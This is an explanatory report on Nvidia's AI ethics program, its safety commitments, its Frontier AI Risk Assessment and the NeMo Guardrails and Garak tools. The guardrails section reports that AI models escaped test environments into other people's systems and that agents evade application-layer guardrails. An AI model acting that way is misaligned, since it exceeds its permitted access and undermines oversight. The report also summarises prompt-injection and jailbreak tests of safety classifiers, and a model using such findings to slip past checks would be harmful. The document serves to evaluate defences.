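# Nvidia's trustworthy AI program, its Frontier AI Risk Assessment and its safety commitments

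## Who runs trustworthy AI at Nvidia, and what the company has signed

Nvidia is an American technology company, based in Santa Clara, California, best known for the chips other companies use to train and run AI models. It released its first graphics processing unit (GPU) in 1999, for video games. GPUs do many calculations at once, which neural networks also need, and Nvidia now dominates the market for AI chips (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). The company also develops its own models, including Nemotron, a family for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), and Cosmos, for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Nvidia says in its sustainability report for fiscal 2026, which ended on 25 January 2026, that it releases nearly one new model or dataset a day, free for anyone to download.

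Nvidia both builds AI models and sells chips, so it has to consider what its models might do, as well as who buys its chips and what those buyers will make. Its trustworthy AI program is about models, as are NeMo Guardrails, its free toolkit for checking what goes into and comes out of a chatbot, and the Frontier AI Risk Assessment, its policy on severe risks from the models it builds. Since 2023, the company has also made a series of voluntary promises to governments.

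### Nikki Pope and her program

Nikki Pope, a lawyer and Nvidia's head of AI and legal ethics, is the public face of the program. She came to AI through work on wrongful convictions. On the Tech'ed Up podcast episode *AI Mythbusting*, she recalled joining the advisory board of the Northern California Innocence Project, which works to exonerate innocent prisoners, in about 2005. She later left the law firm Cooley after ten years to become managing director of the High Tech Law Institute at Santa Clara University. There she researched the predictive algorithms that courts, prosecutors and police use when they set bail, pass sentence or decide how to treat someone under arrest. She found the research "very eye-opening", especially on how such systems treat women and minorities.

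Then a former Cooley partner who had moved to Nvidia called Pope and offered her a new job as head of AI and legal ethics. Pope says she didn't know what that was, but she had been trying to get into Nvidia for years. She joined in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out.

Pope's concerns reflect her background. In the same interview, from around 2024, she argued that people think about "existential threat" all wrong. Her example was a man in Detroit whom police arrested in front of his wife and children after facial recognition software misidentified him. He had a heart attack and lost his job. Pope saw that family's existence as under threat, and argued that the phrase should bring to mind cases like theirs rather than the fate of humanity decades from now. She added that she never understood how AI could threaten humanity "if all you have to do is unplug the computer".

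The Detroit case is a good argument for taking present harms seriously, but the remark about the plug is much weaker. Nvidia gives away the weights of many of its models (the numbers that make up a trained model), and once thousands of people have copies, there is no single computer to unplug. Unplugging a model also depends on somebody noticing the trouble in time, which people who fear losing control of AI doubt will happen. The podcast was light-hearted, and Pope may well have a fuller view. Still, much of what Nvidia has since promised governments is about managing severe risks, and the head of its program was on record as not seeing how the worst of them could happen.

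She probably still has the job. Nvidia's list of speakers from its March 2026 conference, *Hear From Industry Visionaries That Were at GTC 2026*, includes her as senior director for AI and legal ethics. In its sustainability report, Nvidia says its "Head of AI & Legal Ethics" leads the program but gives no name. No news of a successor had surfaced by early December 2026, though she could have been replaced without public notice since March.

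Nvidia doesn't appear to have published whom Nikki Pope reports to. Her official biography, Nvidia's *Nikki Pope*, describes her as in-house counsel, which puts her in the legal department rather than research or engineering. She shared a panel in March 2024 with Iain Cunningham, a deputy general counsel, according to Futurum Group's *AI in Context*, but that doesn't show whether she reports to him. Tim Teter, the company's top lawyer, agreed in November 2026 to answer Congress's questions about chip smuggling (Hargreaves, 2026, *Nvidia GC to face national security questions following CEO Jensen Huang’s return*).

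Pope said on the podcast that her remit covers the vendors Nvidia works with, the models it releases, the data it trains them on, and the uses it "will and will not support or endorse". Her biography describes the role more modestly, as an internal adviser to the teams that build AI systems. Nvidia says its AI Ethics Committee also "advises on generative AI development". The committee's members come from engineering, business, research, public policy and legal. The company discloses little else about it. Nvidia doesn't name the members or a chair, describe any case the committee has considered, or claim that the committee can stop a release.

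It is also unclear how the head of AI and legal ethics reports to the board. Nvidia says its head of sustainability updates a board committee at least twice a year and the full board every year, but it describes no similar arrangement for the AI role.

### Principles, model cards and approvals

The program rests on four principles, which the company sets out on its website in Nvidia's *Trustworthy AI*:

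- **Privacy:** AI should comply with privacy law and also meet social norms about personal data.
- **Safety and security:** systems should perform as intended and avoid "unintended harm and malicious threats".
- **Transparency:** the company should make AI understandable, and explain in non-technical language how a system arrived at its output.
- **Nondiscrimination:** developers should minimize bias and give all groups an equal chance to benefit.

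These principles are broad, and they have more to do with consumer protection and civil rights than with catastrophic risk. None of them specifically mentions, for example, a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, though the safety principle is broad enough to cover it. The transparency principle is the most demanding as written. Researchers understand only part of what happens inside a large language model, so usually no one can accurately explain in plain language how it reached an answer.

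In practice, transparency at Nvidia mostly means model cards, which are public documents that describe what a model does, what data went into it, how the developers tested it and where it falls short. Nvidia has its own extended format, Model Card++, which Pope has written about for the company's developer site. Its cards also cover ethical considerations such as privacy and explainability. Nvidia says more than 1,000 of its models meet the standard. It also publishes blank templates for other developers, and its teams now automate part of the writing.

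A thousand model cards is more documentation than many developers publish, but the count doesn't measure safety. An unsafe model can have a complete card if the card openly describes the problems. Automation also makes it easier to fill in every field without anyone thinking hard about the answers.

Nvidia's sustainability report describes the steps its teams take before releasing a model. When a team registers a model in Nvidia's internal inventory, software built with an outside law firm identifies which legal obligations apply. A dashboard then tracks which essential steps the team has finished, with a current score and a target. Teams must satisfy a set of model requirements and get approval for their datasets before any release, commercial or not. Nvidia has brought in third-party tools for independent testing of high-risk models. Staff also try by hand to make models misbehave (red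 teaming), and they run Garak, a free scanner that tries known kinds of attack on a language model and records which ones work.

Nvidia has an approval process for its models, at least on paper, but it doesn't report how many models failed an approval, went back for changes or were never released. Without those numbers, it's hard for outsiders to tell whether the process is strict or a formality.

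### The White House commitments of 2023

Nvidia signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in September 2023 as one of eight companies in the second group to sign. The others were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had signed that July, and Apple signed in July 2024. Nvidia announced its support in a blog post that also covered its chief scientist Bill Dally's testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Dally said that government and industry should balance encouraging innovation with making sure that companies deploy models responsibly.

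The signatories promised to:

1. red-team their models, with insiders and outsiders, for risks that include chemical, biological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and AI that controls other systems by itself;
2. share information about dangers with governments and other companies;
3. protect the weights of proprietary and unreleased models;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help people recognize AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks;
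6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how safe they are;
7. do research on risks to society, and empower their trust and safety teams;
8. put AI to work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students, workers and citizens adapt to it.

The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. For Nvidia's group, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model. That threshold is lower for a company whose models aren't the best in the world, since each new flagship would normally exceed it. The signatories also said they would keep to the commitments until regulation covering the same issues took effect. President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but nobody withdrew the commitments, and Nvidia still cites them on its website.

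The best evidence on whether Nvidia kept its promises comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025). The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories, using only what the companies had made public by 31 December 2024. A company got a point for an indicator only if the researchers found documents showing it had been met. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team discussed the rest. That's decent agreement, though it also shows that the wording left considerable room for judgement.

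Nvidia scored 15 out of 30 points, or 50.0%. The mean was 53.3%, and scores ranged from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI. The September 2023 group averaged 44.6%, and only IBM, with 53.3%, scored higher than Nvidia in that group. Nvidia was not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work on advanced models, whose six members had the highest scores and averaged 74.4%.

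Nvidia earned seven of those 15 points on measures that almost all 16 companies met. Four were for watermarks and provenance, where 13 other companies also got full marks, many of them only because they make no audio or image models. Every company got the point for reporting capabilities, and every company but Apple got the one for reporting inappropriate uses. The seventh was for belonging to a body for sharing information, and all 16 qualified by joining the US AI Safety Institute's consortium.

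Nvidia scored 0% on protecting model weights, as did ten other companies, including Meta and IBM. (Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%. The lower figure must be right, because with eleven zeros and no full marks the average can't exceed 21%.) Nvidia may still protect its weights, but it scored zero because it had published nothing that satisfied the researchers about its cybersecurity for weights, its detection of insider threats or its limits on which staff can access the weights.

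The study's main limit, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that a company that does excellent work without disclosing it gets the same score as one that does none. Apart from the sixth commitment, on public reporting, the signatories never promised to publish proof, and there are good reasons not to publish every security detail. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points for securing model weights, so companies can disclose something useful without helping thieves.

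The researchers also found no evidence of an empowered trust and safety team at Nvidia. To earn that point, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection qualified, because they had built trust and safety checks into their launch processes and authorized the teams to block malicious users. This indicator bears most directly on Pope's program. Nvidia's more recent account, which describes dedicated risk teams and approvals before release, came out after the study's cutoff and might score better, but it doesn't make clear who at Nvidia can refuse approval.

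Wang and colleagues point out that the White House asked the same things of companies with very different businesses. They give the promise to secure model weights as an example, since it makes little sense for a company that mostly doesn't develop models. This only partly excuses Nvidia, which mainly sells chips but also develops many models. Many of those models are free to download, so there is no need to steal them once they are released, but the commitment explicitly covers unreleased weights, and every open model has a period before its release. None of the eight promises covers chip sales, the business in which Nvidia has the most influence over what everyone else can build.

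### Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists Nvidia among the confirmed attendees, as of 31 October, the day before the summit opened. It names organisations, not people, and no public record has turned up of who went for Nvidia. A law firm's summary, Faegre Drinker's *Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), names Elon Musk, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services. That list, which was not meant to be complete, includes nobody from Nvidia.

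Attending the summit did not commit Nvidia to anything. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the summit's main outcome was the Bletchley Declaration, in which countries agreed on the need to work together on the risks of advanced AI.

The next summit, in Seoul, did ask companies for commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published on 21 May 2024, originally listed sixteen companies, and Nvidia wasn't one of them. Nvidia joined quietly on 7 February 2025. The UK government added names to its document, and MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, noticed that Nvidia was among them, along with the American start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. The UK technology ministry did not respond when MLex asked for comment.

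The central promise was to publish a safety framework, including the point at which a company would refuse to develop or deploy a model. Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment is its response to that promise. The organisers had expected signatories to share their work before the follow-up summit in Paris, which began on the Monday after Nvidia's name was added to the list. Unless it had started before it signed, Nvidia had only a weekend to prepare, compared with nearly nine months for the original signatories.

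### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI also signed, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

The two-page accord describes how a company should check itself. Each company should monitor what its frontier models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should test whether those controls work and make sure any problems are fixed. An independent outside auditor should also assess the controls, and an independent board committee should hear from everyone doing this work.

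Another clause says companies should make sure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models got out of test environments and into other people's systems. These incidents were nowhere near the end of humanity, but they don't fit well with Pope's picture of a machine that stays where it is until someone unplugs it.

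The accord creates no legal duty. President Trump described it as "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In early December the six companies agreed on a timetable with the government's AI task force, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards in place and should aim to have held a meeting of the independent board committee. Huang had briefly left Nvidia in November, but the board reinstated him on 23 November, Huamani and Madhani reported.

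Nvidia already has risk teams under its head of AI and legal ethics, and could presumably present them as the internal team. The auditor would be a bigger change, because having Nvidia's own staff use third-party testing tools is not the same as having an outsider check. The board committee would also be a bigger change, given how little the company has disclosed about how AI risk is reported to its directors. The accord covers the training and deployment of frontier models, so an auditor could follow it fully without reviewing any chip sales.

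Hiring an auditor by December 31 is also the easy part. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

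## How NeMo Guardrails works and how well it performs

Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails toolkit puts checks, called guardrails or rails, between a language model and its users. The companies that make language models already train them to refuse harmful requests, but that training is general, and a business that builds on someone else's model can't easily change it. Etikala (2026), in *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*, gives the example of a bank's customer service agent. Without guardrails, it might explain how to commit check fraud or "happily help you bake a chocolate cake". Training may well prevent the first, but model makers won't train a general-purpose model to refuse cake recipes, so the bank has to add that rule itself.

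Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), who introduced the toolkit in *NeMo Guardrails*, point out that training a new rule into a model usually takes many hand-labelled examples. With the toolkit, a developer writes the rule down, can read it later and can keep it when switching models. Rebedea and colleagues see rails as an addition to training and advise developers to avoid relying on the toolkit alone where possible, especially for safety.

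The paper's five authors, Traian Rebedea, Razvan Dinu, Makesh Sreedhar, Christopher Parisien and Jonathan Cohen, all worked at Nvidia. Nvidia offers the toolkit as part of NeMo, its software suite for building and monitoring AI agents, which suggests it belongs to the software business rather than the legal department. Nikki Pope is not an author of the paper, and although Nvidia lists the toolkit among its controls for AI risk, it doesn't appear to have described a formal link between the toolkit and Pope's program.

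### One message, five kinds of rail

A rail can be very simple. Red Hat Developer's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) defines it as any function that gives a yes or no about a piece of text, for example whether the text is longer than 100 characters. It can also be a second language model with instructions to look for trouble. Nvidia sorts rails into five kinds. Suppose a customer asks the bank's chatbot what it would cost to send $500 abroad from her account:

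1. Input rails check her message when it arrives. They can reject it, or change it, for example by masking her account number before the model sees it.
2. Dialog rails control what happens next: whether to call the model, use a tool or send an answer that the bank wrote in advance.
3. Retrieval rails check any passages that the system looks up, such as a page from the bank's list of fees, and can remove or edit them.
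4. Execution rails check what goes into and comes out of the tools, such as a program that looks up her balance.
5. Output rails check the draft answer, and can block it or take out sensitive data before she sees it.

All five are optional. If a developer installs the toolkit and sets up no rails, it simply forwards every message to the model.

Dialog rails are the toolkit's most distinctive part, and developers write them in Colang, a language Nvidia created for this that mixes English with Python. Say the bank doesn't want its chatbot to discuss politics. A developer creates a label, "ask about politics", and puts a few sample questions under it, such as "Who should I vote for?" The developer then writes a short rule, called a flow, that has the chatbot respond to any message with that label by telling the user it can't answer.

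Suppose a customer asks whether the new tax bill is any good. The toolkit finds the stored samples most similar to her question, gives them to the model along with the conversation so far, and prompts it to label the message. Rebedea and colleagues call this label the message's "canonical form". If the label is "ask about politics", the toolkit takes the next step from the matching flow, and the model writes a polite refusal. If no flow matches, the model proposes the next step, guided by the flows the developer wrote for similar cases.

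The label is the weak point because the model writes it freely instead of picking from a fixed list. It might write "ask about tax policy", which matches nothing, and the chatbot might then give its opinion of the bill.

These steps take extra calls to a model. The chatbot would need only one call to answer the tax question without rails, but with them it needs one for the label and one for the refusal. If the bank also uses a model to check inputs and outputs, the total rises to four. A question that no flow covers takes a fifth call to choose the next step. According to Rebedea and colleagues, the three dialog steps alone cost about three times as much as a plain answer and take about three times as long. Nvidia later added ways to reduce this overhead. *NVIDIA/NeMo-Guardrails v0.6.0*, an early set of release notes, lists a mode that handles the dialog steps in a single call.

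### Nvidia's own tests in 2023

Rebedea and colleagues tested the input and output checks on 200 prompts, half of them harmful and half ordinary requests. Without the checks, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 blocked 24% of the harmful prompts. Adding the input check raised that to 87%, and using both checks raised it to 97% but also blocked 5% of the ordinary requests. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, which had better safety training, blocked 93% of the harmful prompts without the checks. With both checks, it blocked about 99% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the ordinary requests.

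The rails greatly improved the weaker model and slightly improved the better one, gpt-3.5-turbo. The test had only 100 harmful prompts, so the gain for gpt-3.5-turbo was about six prompts.

The dialog rails performed less well. The researchers used 231 messages from bank customers, covering 77 kinds of request, and checked whether each model produced the right label. Text-davinci-003 was right 77% of the time, or 82% if the toolkit also accepted labels with a similar meaning. The gap was wider for gpt-3.5-turbo, at 38% and 73%, because it tended to generate its own wording. With only one stored sample for each kind of request, text-davinci-003's accuracy on exact labels fell to 50%.

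Even in the best case, the system misclassified almost one message in five. Telling politics from banking is easier than telling 77 kinds of banking request apart, so a real chatbot with a few broad rules would probably have done better. Still, a developer could write a good rule and find that it often didn't apply when it should have.

Two further rails dealt with false statements. One checked whether an answer followed from a source text, and was right about 80% of the time. The other asked the model the same question several times and looked for disagreement, on the theory that a model that is making things up will make up something different each time. The researchers tried it on 20 questions with no right answer, such as when the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was established. Text-davinci-003 fell for all of them, and the rail caught 70%. Gpt-3.5-turbo handled 65% properly by itself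 and about 95% with the rail. (An appendix puts the gain at about 25 points, which would make it 90%. With 20 questions, the difference is one question.)

The toolkit's developers ran these small tests on models that are now long out of date. The results show that the idea worked, but they are weak evidence of how well the toolkit performs today.

### The toolkit in 2026

By November 2026 the toolkit had reached version 0.24.1, according to Nvidia's *Release Notes*. The biggest change since 2023 is that developers no longer have to use a general-purpose model for the checks. Nvidia now supplies its own safety classifiers, models trained specifically to sort text into acceptable and unacceptable. Its Nemotron classifiers cover harmful content, off-topic messages and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). Version 0.20.0 added support for a multilingual one, so that the chatbot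 can refuse in the user's language.

Nvidia has also worked to reduce the delay. Version 0.22.0, which GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* (2026) dates to 22 May 2026, extended a faster engine for input and output rails. The model can now start generating its answer while the input check is still running.

Version 0.24.0, released in 2026, fixed a more worrying problem. Previously, when the toolkit couldn't interpret a safety classifier's response, it could count the check as passed. It now reports an error.

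On its product page, Nvidia claims that the toolkit improves compliance with a company's policies while adding about half a second of delay. It gives the improvement as "up to 1.4x" in one place, "over 1.4x" in another and 1.5 times in a description of a benchmark with up to five checks running at once on GPUs. These differences matter less than the fact that the page's text doesn't give the compliance rate without the toolkit. Since compliance can't exceed 100%, a gain of 1.5 times means that the unprotected system followed the policy at most two-thirds of the time. The same gain could be an impressive rise from 60% to 90%, or a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave the system unfit for use.

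Developers seem to like the toolkit. Thoughtworks (2025), a software consultancy that publishes a regular technology guide, rated it "Assess" in April 2024, "Trial" in April 2025 and "Adopt", its top rating, in November 2025. It reported steady adoption across teams building applications from simple chatbots to complex agents. The current edition of the guide doesn't include the toolkit, but Thoughtworks drops older entries because it lacks the time to keep reviewing them, not necessarily because it has changed its mind. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, has partnered with Nvidia to develop and support the toolkit. It offers the rails within its AI platform, where customers can also use them to check agents' tool calls, according to Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*.

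However, adoption is weak evidence of safety. Thoughtworks praises the toolkit's features and how easily it fits into existing software, but it gives no detection rates, so those have to come from outside tests.

### How well the checks work in outside tests

The most useful test of the whole toolkit comes from Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*. They built a system in which a language model reads security alerts and recommends a response, such as blocking an internet address. Attackers can write some of the text in those alerts, so they can insert instructions to the model. The researchers ran 200 malicious entries and 1,000 ordinary ones through the model, first without the toolkit's rails and then with them.

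| | Model alone | With NeMo Guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious entries detected | 25.0% | 94.5% |
| False alarms | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Median delay | 0.31 seconds | 14.14 seconds |

The detection rate is very good, and a single false alarm in 1,000 is excellent. The rails were close to the toolkit's defaults, though the researchers adapted some of the wording to security logs. The delay is very long, however. An entry that passes needs three model calls in a row (input check, answer and output check), and the whole system ran on one Apple computer. Nvidia's half-second figure comes from GPUs running checks in parallel, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that users without Nvidia's hardware shouldn't expect the same speed.

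Koutidis and colleagues then tried to save time by having a small model screen each entry and pass only the suspicious ones to the full set of rails. The median delay fell to 0.18 seconds, but detection fell to 58.0%. When the rails also checked the entries that the small model had cleared, detection went back up to 95.0%, but the time saving disappeared. They concluded that the system should run with a delay or with a human in the loop, not in real time.

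This kind of trade-off is common. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that no guardrail can keep risk low without blocking legitimate requests, slowing responses or making answers less useful. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells its own guardrails, but their argument doesn't depend on whose product is best.

Nvidia's classifiers look worse when tested on their own. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) ran 1,445 prompts through ten publicly available safety classifiers. One was version 3 of Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard, the type that toolkit version 0.20.0 added. It classified 60.7% of the prompts correctly, ranking fifth. It let through 89.8% of the harmless prompts but caught only 44.8% of the harmful ones. The best classifier, from Alibaba, caught 82.0% of those.

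Young also wrote 145 new prompts, in case the classifiers had seen the published ones in training. Nvidia's classifier was 64.8% accurate on the published prompts and 24.1% accurate on the new ones. That comparison is a bit unfair because 500 of the 1,300 published prompts were harmless and nearly all of the new ones were harmful, so a classifier that lets too much through would do worse on the new set. Young's figures imply that Nvidia's classifier caught about half of the harmful published prompts and between a fifth and a quarter of the harmful new ones, which is still a big drop. All the classifiers for which Young reports the comparison did worse on the new prompts, and Alibaba's fell the furthest.

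Nvidia's classifier answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 13.6% of its responses. A user wouldn't normally see that answer when the classifier runs inside the toolkit, but it is hard to interpret as a yes or no, which makes the fix in version 0.24.0 look more important. Young's results don't cover the classifiers Nvidia has released since.

### What rails cannot do

Determined users can get harmful requests past checks of this kind at least some of the time. Even perfect rails would only protect applications whose developers want them, because the rails are part of the software around the model, not the model itself. Someone who downloads an open model's weights doesn't have to install NeMo Guardrails or leave it switched on. A bank has good reason to use rails to avoid embarrassing answers and data leaks, but someone who wants a model's help with a crime will run it without them.

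This matters more for Nvidia than for a company that keeps its models on its own servers. OpenAI or Anthropic can run checks on every conversation with their closed models, even if the customer objects, but Nvidia can't do that for models it gives away. The toolkit therefore does little to address the severe risks that Nvidia's open models pose, such as help with biological weapons, which are covered by the company's promises to governments.

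Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, argues that the toolkit also falls short for agents because its rails don't reason about sequences of actions, so an agent could take several steps that each look harmless but together leak data. Yang was presenting a rival tool, but Nvidia has come to a similar view of guardrails in general. On 28 September 2026, the day before Huang signed the White House accord, the company launched its Open Agent Safety Platform. Wheatley (2026), in *Nvidia debuts enhanced safety controls to rein in rogue AI agents*, reports that Nvidia cited recent incidents as proof that agents can too easily get around guardrails in the application layer, which is where NeMo Guardrails sits. The new platform runs agents in isolated environments and enforces limits from outside, down to the hardware. It is free but optional, so people who don't want limits on their agents don't have to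 use it.

### Garak

Nvidia runs its Garak scanner on open models before release, which is the developer's last chance to fix a problem in every copy. Leon Derczynski, a researcher in language-model security, created Garak, and it became an Nvidia project after he joined the company.

Garak's two main parts are probes, which send the model prompts designed to make it fail in a particular way, and detectors, which check the responses for signs of that failure. Garak reports a failure rate for each kind of attack, which developers can use to decide what to fix. Developers can also scan a whole application with its rails in place. Nvidia publishes scans of a sample chatbot under different sets of rails so developers can compare the protection each set gives.

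Unlike a rail, Garak doesn't block anything, so someone has to act on its results. It also tries only the attacks that someone has already added, so a model can pass every probe and still fail on a new kind of prompt, as the classifiers in Young's test often did.

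## How the Frontier AI Risk Assessment scores risk, and how outsiders scored it

Nvidia wrote the 15-page *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) as its public safety framework for the Seoul commitments. The document explains how the company rates the risk of its models, who has to approve the riskiest ones and which safeguards engineers can use.

Barnaby Simkin is the first author of the Frontier AI Risk Assessment, and his three co-authors are Nikki Pope, Leon Derczynski and Christopher Parisien. The title page gives no job titles. Derczynski created the Garak scanner, and Parisien co-wrote the paper that introduced NeMo Guardrails, so it's unsurprising that much of the document describes Nvidia's products, including the GPUs that make large-scale safety testing feasible.

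Nvidia had published the Frontier AI Risk Assessment by 12 March 2025, the date of an archived copy, about a month after joining the safety commitments. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, linked to the document in March (METR, 2025). The title page reads "Applicable from August 2025", with no explanation for the delay.

Simkin and colleagues promised to review and update the assessment regularly. As of December 2025, METR's list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed update dates for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI but none for Nvidia. Nvidia does not appear to have published a new version since.

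### Is Nvidia a frontier developer?

Simkin and colleagues wrote that Nvidia had no frontier models under development. They defined a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence". The UK government's text of the Seoul commitments defines the term more broadly, as models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. A company whose best model only matches the most advanced ones is therefore a frontier developer under the commitments but not under Nvidia's definition. Taken literally, Nvidia's wording excludes every model already released, because none of them can exceed the most advanced models in existence.

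Elsewhere, Nvidia uses the word "frontier" much more freely. *What Are Frontier Models?*, a page in Nvidia's glossary, defines them as "today's most advanced general-purpose AI models". In March 2026, Nvidia launched a coalition with Mistral AI, Perplexity and others to build open, "frontier-level" models (Nvidia, 2026). On 4 June 2026, it released Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest of the three sizes in the Nemotron 3 family it had announced in December 2025. Nvidia calls the model "frontier-scale" in its model card and credits it with "frontier-level intelligence" in another announcement.

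*Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, ranks Ultra among the best models from a US developer but describes its performance as "not in the top tier". If that's right, Ultra isn't a frontier model under either definition, and Nvidia's marketing is wrong. The coalition is harder to reconcile with the document, because if the coalition's model matches the best in the world, the Seoul commitments will cover it but Nvidia's definition still won't.

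California and the European Union both set thresholds based on computing power. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. As passed, it covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained using over 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

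Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so Ultra would pass the EU's computing threshold at about 30 trillion tokens, a realistic amount for a large model. It would pass California's at about 300 trillion, which is unrealistic. This estimate leaves out computing used after the main training run, but it suggests that the EU's rules on systemic risk could well apply to Nvidia and that California's SB 53 probably doesn't yet.

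Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nvidia's document has no such levels for dangerous capabilities, so it would need substantial work to meet the code.

### From MR1 to MR5

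Nvidia's scoring procedure covers all its AI products, so whether a model counts as "frontier" matters less inside the company. At the design stage, a team rates each product from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy. The highest of the three ratings becomes the product's model risk (MR) score, which determines who has to approve it.

| | MR1 | MR2 | MR3 | MR4 | MR5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
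| **Use** | Retail, entertainment, or no particular industry | Manufacturing, finance, education, farming | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Defense and security | None listed |
| **Capabilities** | Detecting objects, recommending, translating | Generating text, images or speech | Discovering molecules, manipulating images | Biometric identification, or many distinct capabilities | Many undefined capabilities |
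| **Autonomy** | Responds to requests | Deterministic agent | Non-deterministic agent | Autonomous, with human oversight | Autonomous, without user approval |
| **Oversight** | Engineers document test results | Same as MR1 | Engineers also document safeguards and review them periodically | Business unit leader approves a detailed assessment | Independent committee approves a detailed assessment |

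An object-detection model is low risk when it counts stock in a shop under human supervision, but rises to MR3 when it keeps track of surgical instruments in an operating room, because a mistake could injure a patient. This is sensible, and taking the highest rating rather than the average prevents a harmless use from offsetting a dangerous capability.

Some of the ratings are strange, though. A model that discovers molecules gets only MR3 for its capabilities, yet Simkin and colleagues suggest testing whether such models can generate toxic compounds. At MR3, the engineers who built the model can complete the paperwork without anyone else's approval. Military use gets MR4, which requires approval from a business unit leader, who presumably has an interest in making the sale. No intended use is enough by itself to send a model to the committee.

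The "independent committee" may not be very independent, because the only example given is Nvidia's AI Ethics Committee, whose members work for the company.

The line between MR4 and MR5 is also unclear. A large language model can write code, summarize contracts and plan a holiday, and these capabilities could be called either "distinct" or "undefined". The choice can determine whether approval comes from a business leader or the committee, and Simkin and colleagues give no score for any Nemotron model that would settle it.

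A team generally can't lower an MR score by adding safeguards. Software that helps a car see its surroundings, for example, stays at MR3 even if it works perfectly. The exception is that a team can lower an MR5 model to MR4 by testing it under well-defined conditions and technically preventing people from using it outside them. This works for a model on Nvidia's servers, but it's hard to see how it could work for one that anybody can download and modify.

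### Scoring a hazard

The detailed assessment looks at individual hazards, meaning specific things that could go wrong. The team describes what the product is for, lists its hazards, scores each one, chooses safeguards and scores what remains, which is the residual risk. The formula is:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

| | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
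|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequency** | 1 (very low) | 2 (low) or 3 (medium) | 4 (high) |
| **Duration** | 0.5 (transient) | 1 (intermittent) | 2 (permanent) |
| **Speed of onset** | 0.5 (gradual) | 1 (rapid) | 2 (instantaneous) |
| **Detectability** | 0.5 (easy to detect) | 1 (hard to detect) | 2 (latent) |
| **Predictability** | 0.5 (localized) | 1 (uniform) | 2 (random) |

Scores range from 1 (1 × 1 × 1) to 64 (4 × 4 × 4). The two terms in the first bracket, duration and speed of onset, make up what Nvidia calls severity.

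The formula doesn't account for how many people get hurt. Suppose a model might help someone start a pandemic, and the team rates the probability as very low. Even with the maximum for everything else, the hazard scores 1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 16. A shop's chatbot that often quotes wrong prices can score higher. If the errors are instant and random, but customers spot them easily and staff soon correct them, the hazard scores 4 × (0.5 + 2) × (0.5 + 2) = 25.

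A sensible reviewer would not act on that ranking, even though the formula is meant for ranking risks. Simkin and colleagues say that the exact score for a single risk offers little insight and that the scores are useful for comparing risks across models.

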